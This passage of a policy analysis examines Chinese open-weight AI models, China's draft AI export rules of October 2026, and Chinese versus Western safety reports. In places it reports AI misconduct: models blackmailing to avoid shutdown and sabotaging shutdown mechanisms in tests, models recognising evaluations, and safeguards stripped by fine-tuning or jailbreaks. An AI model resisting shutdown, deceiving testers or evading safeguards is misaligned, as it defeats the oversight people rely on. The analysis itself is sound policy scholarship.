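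The gap may be closing too. UK AISI warned that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking capabilities became available without the same safeguards. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) takes this to mean that the balance between attack and defence is about to change. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the warning came from a government institute. In DigiChina's forum, the analyst Xiaomeng Lu argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more concerned as the models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, officials rely less on the lag than they used to.

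Some dangers will appear first in open-weight models rather than closed American ones, because only open weights let thousands of strangers retrain a model, remove its refusals and combine it with other software. China published the strongest open weights in 2026, and the country that does so will see the results before anyone else.

### Defenders gain too

When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's model, the American models it tried refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2. This was a benefit of having a capable model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face could also have got help from an American company willing to give known defenders special access, but arranging that takes time a victim may not have.

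Z.AI made cyber defence a large part of its case for GLM-5.3. The company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI reported vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

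These services are useful but do not depend on open weights. Z.AI can scan a project's code on its own machines and send the results to the maintainers, as a company with a closed model could. Publishing the weights lets defenders scan code privately and without Z.AI's permission, but it gives attackers the same privacy.

After defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. An attacker needs to find only one machine without the fix. Open models therefore help defenders most when defenders have time to patch the flaws a model finds before attackers get the same model.

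### Safeguards before release

Webster thinks officials who become more worried about biological or chemical weapons could respond without banning open weights. They could require developers to keep dangerous information out of training data or to train models to refuse certain requests. China's generative AI rules already cover several stages of development, so officials could build on them.

Refusals are the weaker of the two measures. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaking and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around even safeguards that resist adversarial prompts well.

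Filtering the training data is harder to undo, and it probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out detailed papers on making a pathogen more dangerous, and the model may still write good software and answer most medical questions. But exploiting a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Removing that knowledge would probably make the model worse at programming, one of the main things companies like Moonshot and Z.AI compete on.

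Safeguards also conflict with the defensive argument, because stronger refusals would have made GLM-5.2 less useful to Hugging Face. After Z.AI published GLM-5.3, one user complained in a Hugging Face post titled *More refusals than 5.2* that the new model refused in the same language as Claude. A single complaint is not enough to establish how much Z.AI had changed.

### Consultations and a delayed release

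Officials were considering limits even before K3 appeared. Reuters reported in early July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China says the options went as far as barring public release. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the meetings also suggested that people who leak or steal AI technology could be prosecuted under national security legislation.

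These proposals seem to have been at least partly about protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Arcesati considers it unclear whether the government was more worried about dangerous models or about losing know-how. A government worried about losing know-how would restrict its most advanced models even if they were harmless, while one worried about public safety would restrict a smaller model that was good at designing pathogens.

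Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin at the conference that they felt no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin suggests that the companies had not heard everything, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than an end to all open releases. The first explanation is hard to apply to Z.AI, because Reuters reported that it attended the ministry's meetings. A narrow restriction would fit both accounts, since a company can discuss limits on a few future models without feeling pressure to close its existing ones.

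The idea of graded release was also reaching the public. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining why different models might need different controls, much as Chen Bing had proposed to the legal scholars in May. State media seldom promote such an idea if the leadership opposes it, though a commentary account cannot set policy.

The clearest change in practice came from the company Z.AI, which announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, then published them by 29 August. Z.AI acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified the model. Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September reported both this staged release and warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

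The delay gave defenders a head start of about two weeks. That may be enough for the maintainers of a large project such as Linux to fix a serious flaw, but many hospitals and small companies take months to install fixes. Z.AI would have protected them better by waiting until most users had updated the affected software, though a competitor might have released a similar model in the meantime.

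## The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, less than three months after Moonshot AI published K3's weights, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of the technologies, which is open for public comment until 15 November and has no force until the ministries adopt it. The announcement also imposed a duty to register exports of the listed technologies, which took effect on 16 October.

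### Registering before export

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, which the ministries have revised several times since 2001. It would prohibit the export of 14 of them and restrict the other 26, which exporters would need a licence to sell abroad. The additions include AI technologies, 12 technologies from the solar industry and five from biomedicine.

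Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies need only register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register deals that were under way but not complete on 16 October.

The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the price. These items suit a sale to a single customer. A company that publishes weights has no particular recipient, releases them to every country at once and usually charges nothing. The form's main items do not include safety test results, and the announcement does not make registration depend on them.

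### Size, computing power and rank

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the draft's limits for the core technology of large models. It is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

1. Training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

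Engineers commonly estimate training operations by multiplying the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and, according to its technical report, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit. V3 had 671 billion parameters in all, which was also well below the size limit, so it could have been covered only under the ranking test.

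The ranking test is therefore the most important of the three for efficient developers, and also the vaguest. K3 and GLM-5.3 are much stronger in some skills than others, so whether they are in the top ten depends on who does the ranking and what they test. A developer also has to judge this before release, when its model has not yet appeared in any public ranking.

A model's rank can also change while its abilities stay the same. A model in ninth place in October may be in fifteenth by the spring. Using rank makes sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead, since a country has less reason to guard a model that others have overtaken. Rank makes less sense as a measure of danger. Supporters of the marginal-risk approach might answer that an overtaken model adds less harm, but that is true only if people can download the models that overtook it.

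### Core data and important data

Two further rules depend on a model's training data. The draft would prohibit the export of models that are trained on China's "core data" and then offer a service, and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data". Both terms come from Chinese data law. Core data bear on national security, vital parts of the economy or major public interests. Important data are a wider class of data that could endanger security, the economy or public health if leaked or misused. Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, says these rules apply to models of any size.

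There is a sound reason for the draft rules. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and someone with the weights can search for those parts at leisure. A small model trained on the control records of a power grid could reveal more sensitive information than a large one trained on public web pages.

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the researcher Zhao Qiuyan, who describes the scheme as a ban on "core large models" and a restriction on "important" ones. This is misleading, because "core" and "important" describe the data used, not the models. Moonshot AI's K3 could be the most important model in China and still fall outside the ban if the company used no core data.

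The draft also covers AI agents. According to Rong, it restricts agent technology that can, for example, split a job into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of the steps, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time. These thresholds are not high. If each of 20 steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the agent finishes the whole job only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). A good travel-booking agent might pass the tool test. High-performance agents made mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure would move up to the prohibited class.

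### What counts as an export

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that the question in each case is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Selling answers from a model does not count. Installing the model on a foreign customer's machines does. For a restricted model, the ministry's explanations come to this:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment once the list is final |
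|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or API | Not an export of technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of technology |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export; an automatic licence may apply |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Export; needs a licence |
| Publishes weights for the first time | Export; automatic licence |
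| Leaves online weights that are already public | Outside the rules |

The exemption for APIs would leave a gap in the rule on important data. By asking a model enough questions, a foreign user can sometimes get it to repeat training data it memorised, without having the weights. The export list would not cover this, though other Chinese data laws may.

The fourth and fifth rows are stranger, because they restrict a private transfer more than open publication. If a bank in Singapore wanted to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines, the developer would need a licence to give it a copy under a confidential contract. If the developer instead published the weights for everyone, including the bank, the licence would be automatic. A regulator worried about criminals would do the reverse, since the bank is a known customer under contract and anyone could download the published weights.

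Giving weights privately to foreign ministries or regional computing centres would also involve more paperwork than releasing them openly. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization may be an exception, since the ministry promises them "more convenience and support" for joint projects.

### What the rules allow for open weights

Two provisions protect open release. The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. That exclusion does not cover a first release, because weights are not public until someone publishes them. For that step, the ministry's spokesperson said, open-sourcing AI technology will qualify for "automatic licensing and other convenience measures", so companies can basically export as soon as they report (即报即出). Xinhua carried the same explanation that evening.

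China already uses automatic licences for some goods, mainly to keep track of trade, and officials must grant them to anyone who applies. If they work the same way here, the government will learn of each major release in advance but will not judge it. The word "basically" (基本) leaves officials some discretion, and neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's remarks included grounds for refusing an application.

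The convenience presumably does not extend to prohibited technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that prohibited technologies may not be exported at all, while companies can apply for a licence to export restricted ones. A model trained on core data could then not be published, even if its answers were harmless.

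"Public domain" here must mean available to the public, not free of copyright, since K3's licence still imposes conditions on large hosting businesses. The old ambiguity of *kaiyuan* has become a legal question because the exclusion covers only what a company has actually released. Anyone may go on using K3's weights, but if Moonshot AI sold its unpublished training methods to a foreign company, it would be exporting restricted technology.

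### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test regardless of its rank or training compute. But its weights have been public since July, so the exclusion covers them. Moonshot AI does not have to withdraw them, and nobody abroad needs permission to run them. A successor of the same size would be restricted until its release and would need registration now or an automatic licence later.

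DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but Rong places it in the world's top ten, so it is restricted for that reason alone. DeepSeek has published the model's full weights under the MIT licence, and Rong concludes that the new rules will have no real effect on it, or on the open versions of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

Among companies with very large models, the draft would most restrict those that do not publish them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but Baidu keeps it closed. Baidu could still sell access to it abroad through an API, but would need a licence to install it in a foreign customer's data centre.

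### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On 23 October, a week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 added in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) that MiniMax's registration covers some models it had recently released and some it was about to release.

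These registrations are good evidence that the government is not blocking open weights, but little evidence about safety. The companies had registered, which is less than being approved. A week is also a short time to test several large models for dangerous abilities, and nobody has reported that officials did so.

A brokerage analyst told 财联社 that the route for exporting general open models was now clearer, even as controls on sensitive technology tightened. The founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses welcomed the precedent, saying that before the draft, companies had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and many held back. That problem remains, because the ministry says exporters must decide for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology. The two Dacheng lawyers whom Yuyuan Tantian interviewed still hoped for clearer instructions.

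### Yuyuan Tantian's defence

Yuyuan Tantian denies that the draft marks a change of direction. It accuses the United States of sorting countries into trusted and untrusted groups, and argues that Chinese rules instead use measurable limits and regulate the act of exporting, whoever the buyer is. This is broadly true of the three tests for models, but the extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization does depend on which countries have joined.

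Its more interesting argument is that research institutes and governments can test a leading model for danger without having built one themselves, because training takes tens of thousands of chips and testing takes far fewer resources. Open weights help because they let outsiders reproduce a problem and build tools against it. The British and American assessment of K3 showed that testing does take far fewer resources, but this is an argument for requiring a test before release. If many bodies can test a model with modest resources, it is hard to see why a ministry that will know of each release in advance should not ask for the results.

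### Is the door closing?

Yuyuan Tantian said that people in the markets and foreign policy circles were asking whether China was about to stop exporting AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) called the proposals China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to its competition with Washington. Rong, writing for Chinese readers, saw a new stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first. Concordia AI disagreed with the gloomier forecasts, concluding in its 29 October newsletter that the draft did not mean the end of Chinese open weights.

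Concordia AI is right about the rules as written. The draft is also milder than what officials discussed in the summer. RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026) reports that the restrictions discussed then might have extended to open-weight models.

The pessimists have a better case about what comes next. Until October, a Chinese company could put a frontier model online without telling the Commerce Ministry. Under the final rules it would need a licence, even if an automatic one, and the ministry could later restrict automatic licensing without a new law on open source. Because of the ranking test, the licence requirement would always apply to the best current models. Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted that the largest models would need licences, though not so soon.

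### Misuse, loss of control or keeping technology at home

The ministry gives misuse as its first reason. The draft would prohibit exporting AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, which the spokesperson said could help "non-state actors" attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. It would also restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. These entries come closest to Huang Li's proposed ban on publishing dangerous weights, but they seem to describe specialised tools. K3 is a general programming model that can also write attack code. If that ability made it a malicious-code technology, most good models would be illegal to export, which the ministries plainly do not intend. If it does not, K3's hacking skill has no effect on how the draft classifies it.

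Concern about loss of control has even less influence on the details. The spokesperson mentioned keeping AI under human control and the danger of technology getting out of control (技术失控), but none of the three tests measures whether a model deceives its users or resists being shut down. The limits for agents do measure a kind of independence, but the rules apply only when the technology leaves China, and an agent that escapes from its operator is no less dangerous inside the country.

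Most of the evidence points to the third aim. The list also includes the design of AI chips, the fast links between chips in large clusters, and voiceprint recognition. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the catalogue would help stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. Yuyuan Tantian mentions transfers of sensitive technology disguised as business partnerships. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists protecting core technologies among the main purposes, alongside national security and continued openness.

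The timing fits this reading. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, before K3 was public. They were then dealing with Manus, a company that had developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus announced that it would remain independent. Rong says the case pushed the export rules forward. Requiring registration when control of a technology passes to a foreign party would have covered that kind of sale.

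The draft rules are meant to keep technology at home, but they make it easy to give the best models away. A published model doesn't give any single competitor an advantage, and it brings Chinese companies users and influence abroad, while their methods, engineers and chips stay under Chinese control. The draft combines the arguments for protecting know-how and for open source, both of which concern China's position. Chen Bing's tiers also combined them, but would have required a security assessment for frontier models, where the draft offers an automatic licence.

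Safety suffers most from this combination. A small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, but was trained without core or important data, would not meet any of the three tests for models. Unless another entry in the draft covered it, its developer could publish it without even an automatic licence. On 3 December, DeepSeek promised to compare each model with what people can already download. That comes closer to measuring the danger, but DeepSeek tests its own models.

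## How the Chinese reports differ from Western safety reports

Ten months before DeepSeek promised to measure what each release adds, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the same test and explained why it is hard to apply. It is the obvious report to compare with the Chinese ones, although it is only loosely "Western". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner in Montreal, chairs it, and the British government's AI Security Institute provides much of its staff. But the writing group includes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua are senior advisers. China also nominated a member of the panel that gave technical feedback on the drafts. The panel endorsed no policy, so the Chinese government is not committed to the findings.

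### The International AI Safety Report on open weights

Bengio's team give considerable space to the benefits of open weights, and most of what they say on the subject would fit in ModelScope's own report. Training a leading model costs so much that communities with few resources risk missing out on AI unless they can download one. The team therefore call open weights "critical for enabling global majority participation in AI development". They mention models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. For models too weak to be dangerous, they accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

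Their account of the risks covers the familiar problems that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals and that nobody can recall released copies. It also includes the less obvious danger that open release can make closed models less safe. Attackers can study an open-weight model in private, find tricks that defeat its safeguards, and then try them on similar closed models.

The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Retraining can remove them, but filtering dangerous material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. The model may lose some useful abilities as a result. OpenAI used some of the newer protective methods in gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, and reported that the models did not reach its threshold for high capability even after hostile fine-tuning. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and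 Bengio's team warn that testers still cannot reliably tell how well safeguards would resist real attackers.

In February 2026, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap may be smaller in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the British institute put it at four to seven months. A smaller gap makes an open release look less risky to testers who compare it with closed models, because the closed models can already do nearly as much.

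Bengio's team say they make no specific policy recommendations. They ask whether open models need special requirements, such as stricter tests, or special exemptions, and leave the choice to governments. But they come very close to a recommendation in one sentence, which says that to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without ...", and that the tests should account for attackers who remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. This standard is more demanding for developers than the five-point agenda from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua, though the team give no test score that should block a release.

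The Chinese literature is ahead on liability. Bengio's team say it is unclear who should be liable when an open model that someone has altered causes harm. China's Scholars' Draft had already proposed an answer in 2024, though it was generous to the publisher.

### What Fudan's researchers took from it

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a commentary on the report the same month. The centre's English notice for the commentary, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), cites the report's 100 experts from more than 30 countries and presents its subject as a balance between risks and opportunities. Liu and Yuan ask whether people have become safer over the past year or face a more complex situation. The notice does not mention open weights.

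Yuan Luming also worked on the much longer July report by Yao Xu's team at the centre, which shows more clearly which of Bengio's findings the centre found useful. The Fudan team cite the international report's estimate that AI agents could complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and its warning that people have less chance to intervene before a more autonomous system does harm. They do not use that report's chapter on open weights, although they write at length about Chinese open models as an international public good.

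The Chinese reports also discuss who gets the technology, which Bengio's team treat only briefly. They argue that governance must both prevent risks and find ways for more countries to obtain AI, afford it and use it well. Language is one of their better examples. Companies charge for closed models by the token, and most leading models split a sentence into far fewer tokens in English than in Swahili, Thai or Amharic. A firm that works in Amharic may therefore pay several times as much as an English-speaking competitor to send the same sentence.

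Open weights remove the fee but solve only part of this problem, because the model still comes with its method of splitting text, and extra tokens need extra computing. Local developers can at least improve how well a model handles their languages. The Fudan team report that a group in Uganda built Sunflower, a model covering 31 Ugandan languages, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. It is intended for government offices, clinics, schools and community services. This is better evidence of access for a poor country than the projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, though the team give no figures on how well Sunflower works or how many people use it.

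Leaving out the chapter on open weights matters because the Fudan team warn in the same study about technology like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software and infrastructure during its first month of closed testing. They write that if such technology became public or someone misused it, the flaws could be enough to paralyse critical infrastructure within a very short time. Later they recommend that China help its open models to spread abroad. These views are consistent if the published models stay well short of Mythos, but then someone has to decide how capable a model may be before its developer must withhold it, and the Fudan team do not say who.

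### The tiers in Beyond the Binary

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. They dated their proposal 30 July 2025, a few days after the Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua report came out.

| Model | Access |
|---|---|
| Most models | Anyone may download the weights |
| Models above a safety threshold that have clear scientific value | Approved researchers may download the weights and must keep them secure |
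| Risky models that a wider group wants to study | Users work with the model in a closed environment (a sandbox) and never receive the weights |
| Models too dangerous for any of these arrangements | Possibly no release |

They compare the second tier with UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health records. The comparison works for the approval process but less well for leaks, because leaked weights would give everyone a dangerous model, whereas leaked health records harm the people in them.

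A model moves out of the first tier when it crosses a safety threshold. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would test their models against specific threats. They could then back precise safety claims with evidence and argument in a "safety case", a format the British institute has worked on. The proposal contains no numerical thresholds, so officials assessing a hypothetical hacking model like the one from Chengdu would know which kind of test to demand, but not whether finding 60 flaws out of 100 is too many.

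Their own examples show how hard it will be to set numerical thresholds. They discuss two American studies of AI and biological weapons, one from the National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create such a weapon without a great deal of human expertise, but the RAND study was much more urgent in tone. The National Academies study focused on specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, while RAND's focused on general language models. Safety institutes that likewise focused on different kinds of AI could set very different thresholds in good faith.

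Özcan and colleagues also compare Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had warned might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download. They call the two models functionally similar. R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, but they admit that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The example therefore proves less than they suggest, because R1 may have been better at mathematics but worse at tasks involving pathogens. It does show that the public had no way to find out whether this was so.

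Even a good threshold depends on reliable tests. According to Bengio's team, models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

Chen Bing's tiers resemble these in form but also depend on how strategic a technology is. Özcan and colleagues base their tiers on danger alone, which makes their approach closer to Huang Li's list. But they expect that the United States may keep its most advanced models closed as national security assets, so the motive behind Chen's tiers is not unique to China.

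### Five points of comparison

The table compares texts that argue for access to open models with texts that assess their dangers. Each entry cites a supporting text.

| | Chinese policy reports | Western safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How can more countries obtain and use AI? (Yao Xu) | How much danger does a release add? (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
| Whose losses count most | People who have to go without AI (Yao Xu) | Victims of attacks that a model makes easier (Özcan and colleagues) |
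| Evidence | A survey of people who use open models (the Shanghai Jiao Tong report of July 2025) | Experiments on safeguards, and benchmark scores (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
| Loss of control | A danger of advanced AI, in a different chapter from open models (Yao Xu) | A brief mention in the chapter on open weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
| Remedy | More open models, computing power and training (Yao Xu) | Tests before release, then access by tier (Özcan and colleagues) |

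The difference in the first row can affect what happens to a model. Suppose a new open model is slightly better at hacking than any other downloadable model, and is also the first to work well in 30 African languages. Someone who asks only about added danger will count the hacking against it and ignore the languages, while someone who asks only about access will do the opposite. Officials need both answers before deciding whether to allow its release.

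The two sides overlap more than the table can show on whose losses count. Bengio's team count exclusion as a loss, and report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Fudan team also count the victims of misuse, and point out that poorer countries are less able to detect and resist AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfakes, so more of the harm may fall on them. The people who gain most from an open-weight release may therefore also be the least protected from its misuse. The Fudan team raise poorer countries' vulnerability when they discuss cooperation on safety, but do not apply the point to the models they want China to supply.

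None of the Chinese or Western texts discussed here estimates both the harms and the benefits of releasing a model. The Chinese policy reports count downloads, users and national projects, but do not measure harm. Western writers have measured how easily safeguards can be removed, but know much less about the benefits. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there are few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They rely instead on research into ordinary open-source software, including one study's projection that it will add about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run. That figure may be a poor guide to AI models, which cost far more to run.

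The Chinese and Western reports differ least on loss of control. The Fudan team take it seriously and give examples of deception in tests. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of scenarios in which it faced shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 per cent of runs. Both are closed American models, and the team don't discuss how anyone would correct such behaviour in a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. At the same forum in July, their centre released a separate report on superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), under the philosopher Yang Qingfeng. Bengio's team likewise give loss of control its own chapter. In their chapter on open weights, they say only that developers who build on a model inherit its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring. Neither side has done much to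 examine whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely, as Concordia AI found when it left the subject out of its framework.

The remedies are easier to combine than the arguments for them. A government could pay for computing centres in poorer countries and also require tests before models are released. The remedies conflict only for models above the threshold, where someone has to choose between access and caution.

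The two teams also face the same difficulty over timing. Bengio's team call it an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The Fudan team use an older name, the Collingridge dilemma, which describes the problem that a technology's effects become clear only when it is too widespread to control easily. They worry that people may fail to notice when AI reaches human-level generality, or may wrongly think it has and suppress useful work. Open weights are an extreme case, though neither team applies its dilemma to them at length.

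### Comparing like with like

Much of the contrast in the table comes from comparing scientific reviews with policy essays. A scientific review has to report evidence on several sides, while a policy essay can select what supports its proposal. The difference between Chinese and Western tests is smaller. CAICT's coding assessments and Concordia AI's risk index measured how far a model would help an attacker, as British and American tests do.

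Technical writers in China and elsewhere also cite much of the same work. Tse and colleagues cite the international report, the British institute's study of how far open models lag in hacking, and an earlier Concordia AI report on open-sourcing foundation models responsibly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the international report, a safety benchmark from Beijing, and the second version of a risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

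Among policy essays the difference was larger, at least in 2025. The Shanghai Jiao Tong report and *Beyond the Binary*, published within days of each other, both call for responsible openness, but only *Beyond the Binary*, the European essay, explains what should happen to a model that is too dangerous to publish. By the following spring, Chen Bing and Huang Li had proposed Chinese answers. Neither side's proposals contain a usable threshold, so it is hard to say that the Chinese authors still lag behind.

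Chinese advocacy for open models has a close American counterpart too, which large technology companies signed in the summer of 2026.

### The American open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, while Washington was discussing a ban on Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft later counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the launch of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, but the letter does not mention China.

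Its arguments resemble those in the Chinese reports. The signatories say that open weights let small firms, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train one. They say customers also keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. The signatories connect open weights with American sovereignty too. Like ModelScope, they argue that openness helps safety because more people can look for faults, and they say it may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

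The commercial interests are similar as well. Microsoft and Amazon, like Alibaba, rent out computers on which customers run open models, and Nvidia sells the chips. Google and OpenAI earn much of their AI revenue from closed models, so their support is a little more surprising, but signing did not oblige them to publish anything. The main difference is that ModelScope and the Fudan team speak for developing countries, while the American companies say open models are supposed to benefit factories, farms and classrooms in the United States.

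The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, yet they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". With open weights, harm may be demonstrated only after thousands of people have copies. Özcan and colleagues had warned a year earlier that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The signatories favour testing models with benchmarks and by trying to break their safeguards, but do not ask for either before release.

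Anthropic did not sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei called open models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities, a condition that the Chinese reports usually leave out when they use the same phrase.

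Amodei disagreed with the letter on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that in biology it may help attackers more. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Unlike Özcan and colleagues, Amodei does not say what should happen when a model fails the tests.

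Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) found that the reply subtly undermined the letter by shifting the discussion to chips and Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if rivals had to slow down, so its statement deserves the same suspicion as Alibaba's praise of open release. But the merits of the biological argument do not depend on who makes it, and the letter does not specifically answer it.

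American policy at the time was roughly the opposite of what Amodei wanted. The Next Web reported that the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, but that it apparently did not cover open ones. Özcan and colleagues had urged the European Union to avoid this kind of system, in which closed models get close scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. The Fudan team observes that Western governments have played down safety in favour of competition, and cites the renaming of the British and American safety institutes. This suggests that Western safety reports reflect the work of researchers more than the policies of Western governments.

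### Inclusion as an excuse, safety as a barrier

Western critics can object that Chinese authors use arguments about inclusion to avoid measuring risk. A developer with a dangerous model can point to clinics in Uganda and say that any limit would deprive them, even if the clinics need only a small translation model that nobody wants to restrict. Özcan and colleagues warn that without investment in safety, "accessibility risks turning into exposure". The policy reports give grounds for this objection. The Shanghai Jiao Tong report has no test that could stop a release, and the Zhejiang report on the AI divide has only one paragraph on the safety of open models.

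A Chinese author could correctly reply that Chinese institutions do measure risk, and that delay also harms people, whom safety researchers seldom count. But the authors who argue for access do little of this testing themselves and make little use of the results. A benefit to clinics doesn't justify leaving the danger unmeasured, because clinics would be safer if someone checked the model first. So it is fair to criticize particular reports for not measuring risk, though it would be unfair to extend that criticism to Chinese research as a whole.

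The Chinese side charges that safety protects the companies and countries already in the lead. Jiang Tianjiao, a member of the Fudan team, wrote in July that AI should not become a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries, and recommended open source and wider sharing of technology. In its study, the team urges China to keep security concerns from dominating AI governance. Amodei's statement is evidence for the charge, since it combines safety tests with tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. All of these measures would affect Chinese companies, and Anthropic's customers would have fewer alternatives. Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's.

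Mandatory tests can also favour large companies unintentionally. If a test cost $1 million, it would add about 18 per cent to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, but only 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $300 million model. The exemption for weaker models would not help a company like DeepSeek, which makes strong models on a small budget.

Amodei can answer that the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and that the arguments for the two policies are separate. The chip controls are meant to keep China behind, whereas a test could allow a Chinese model's release as easily as an American one's. A Chinese official can accept testing and still reject the chip controls. Amodei also concedes that testing has to be global to work, which requires China's agreement. He thinks China may agree because it does not want AI-made biological weapons either. That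 agreement will be harder to get while the same people are asking Washington to cut off China's chips.

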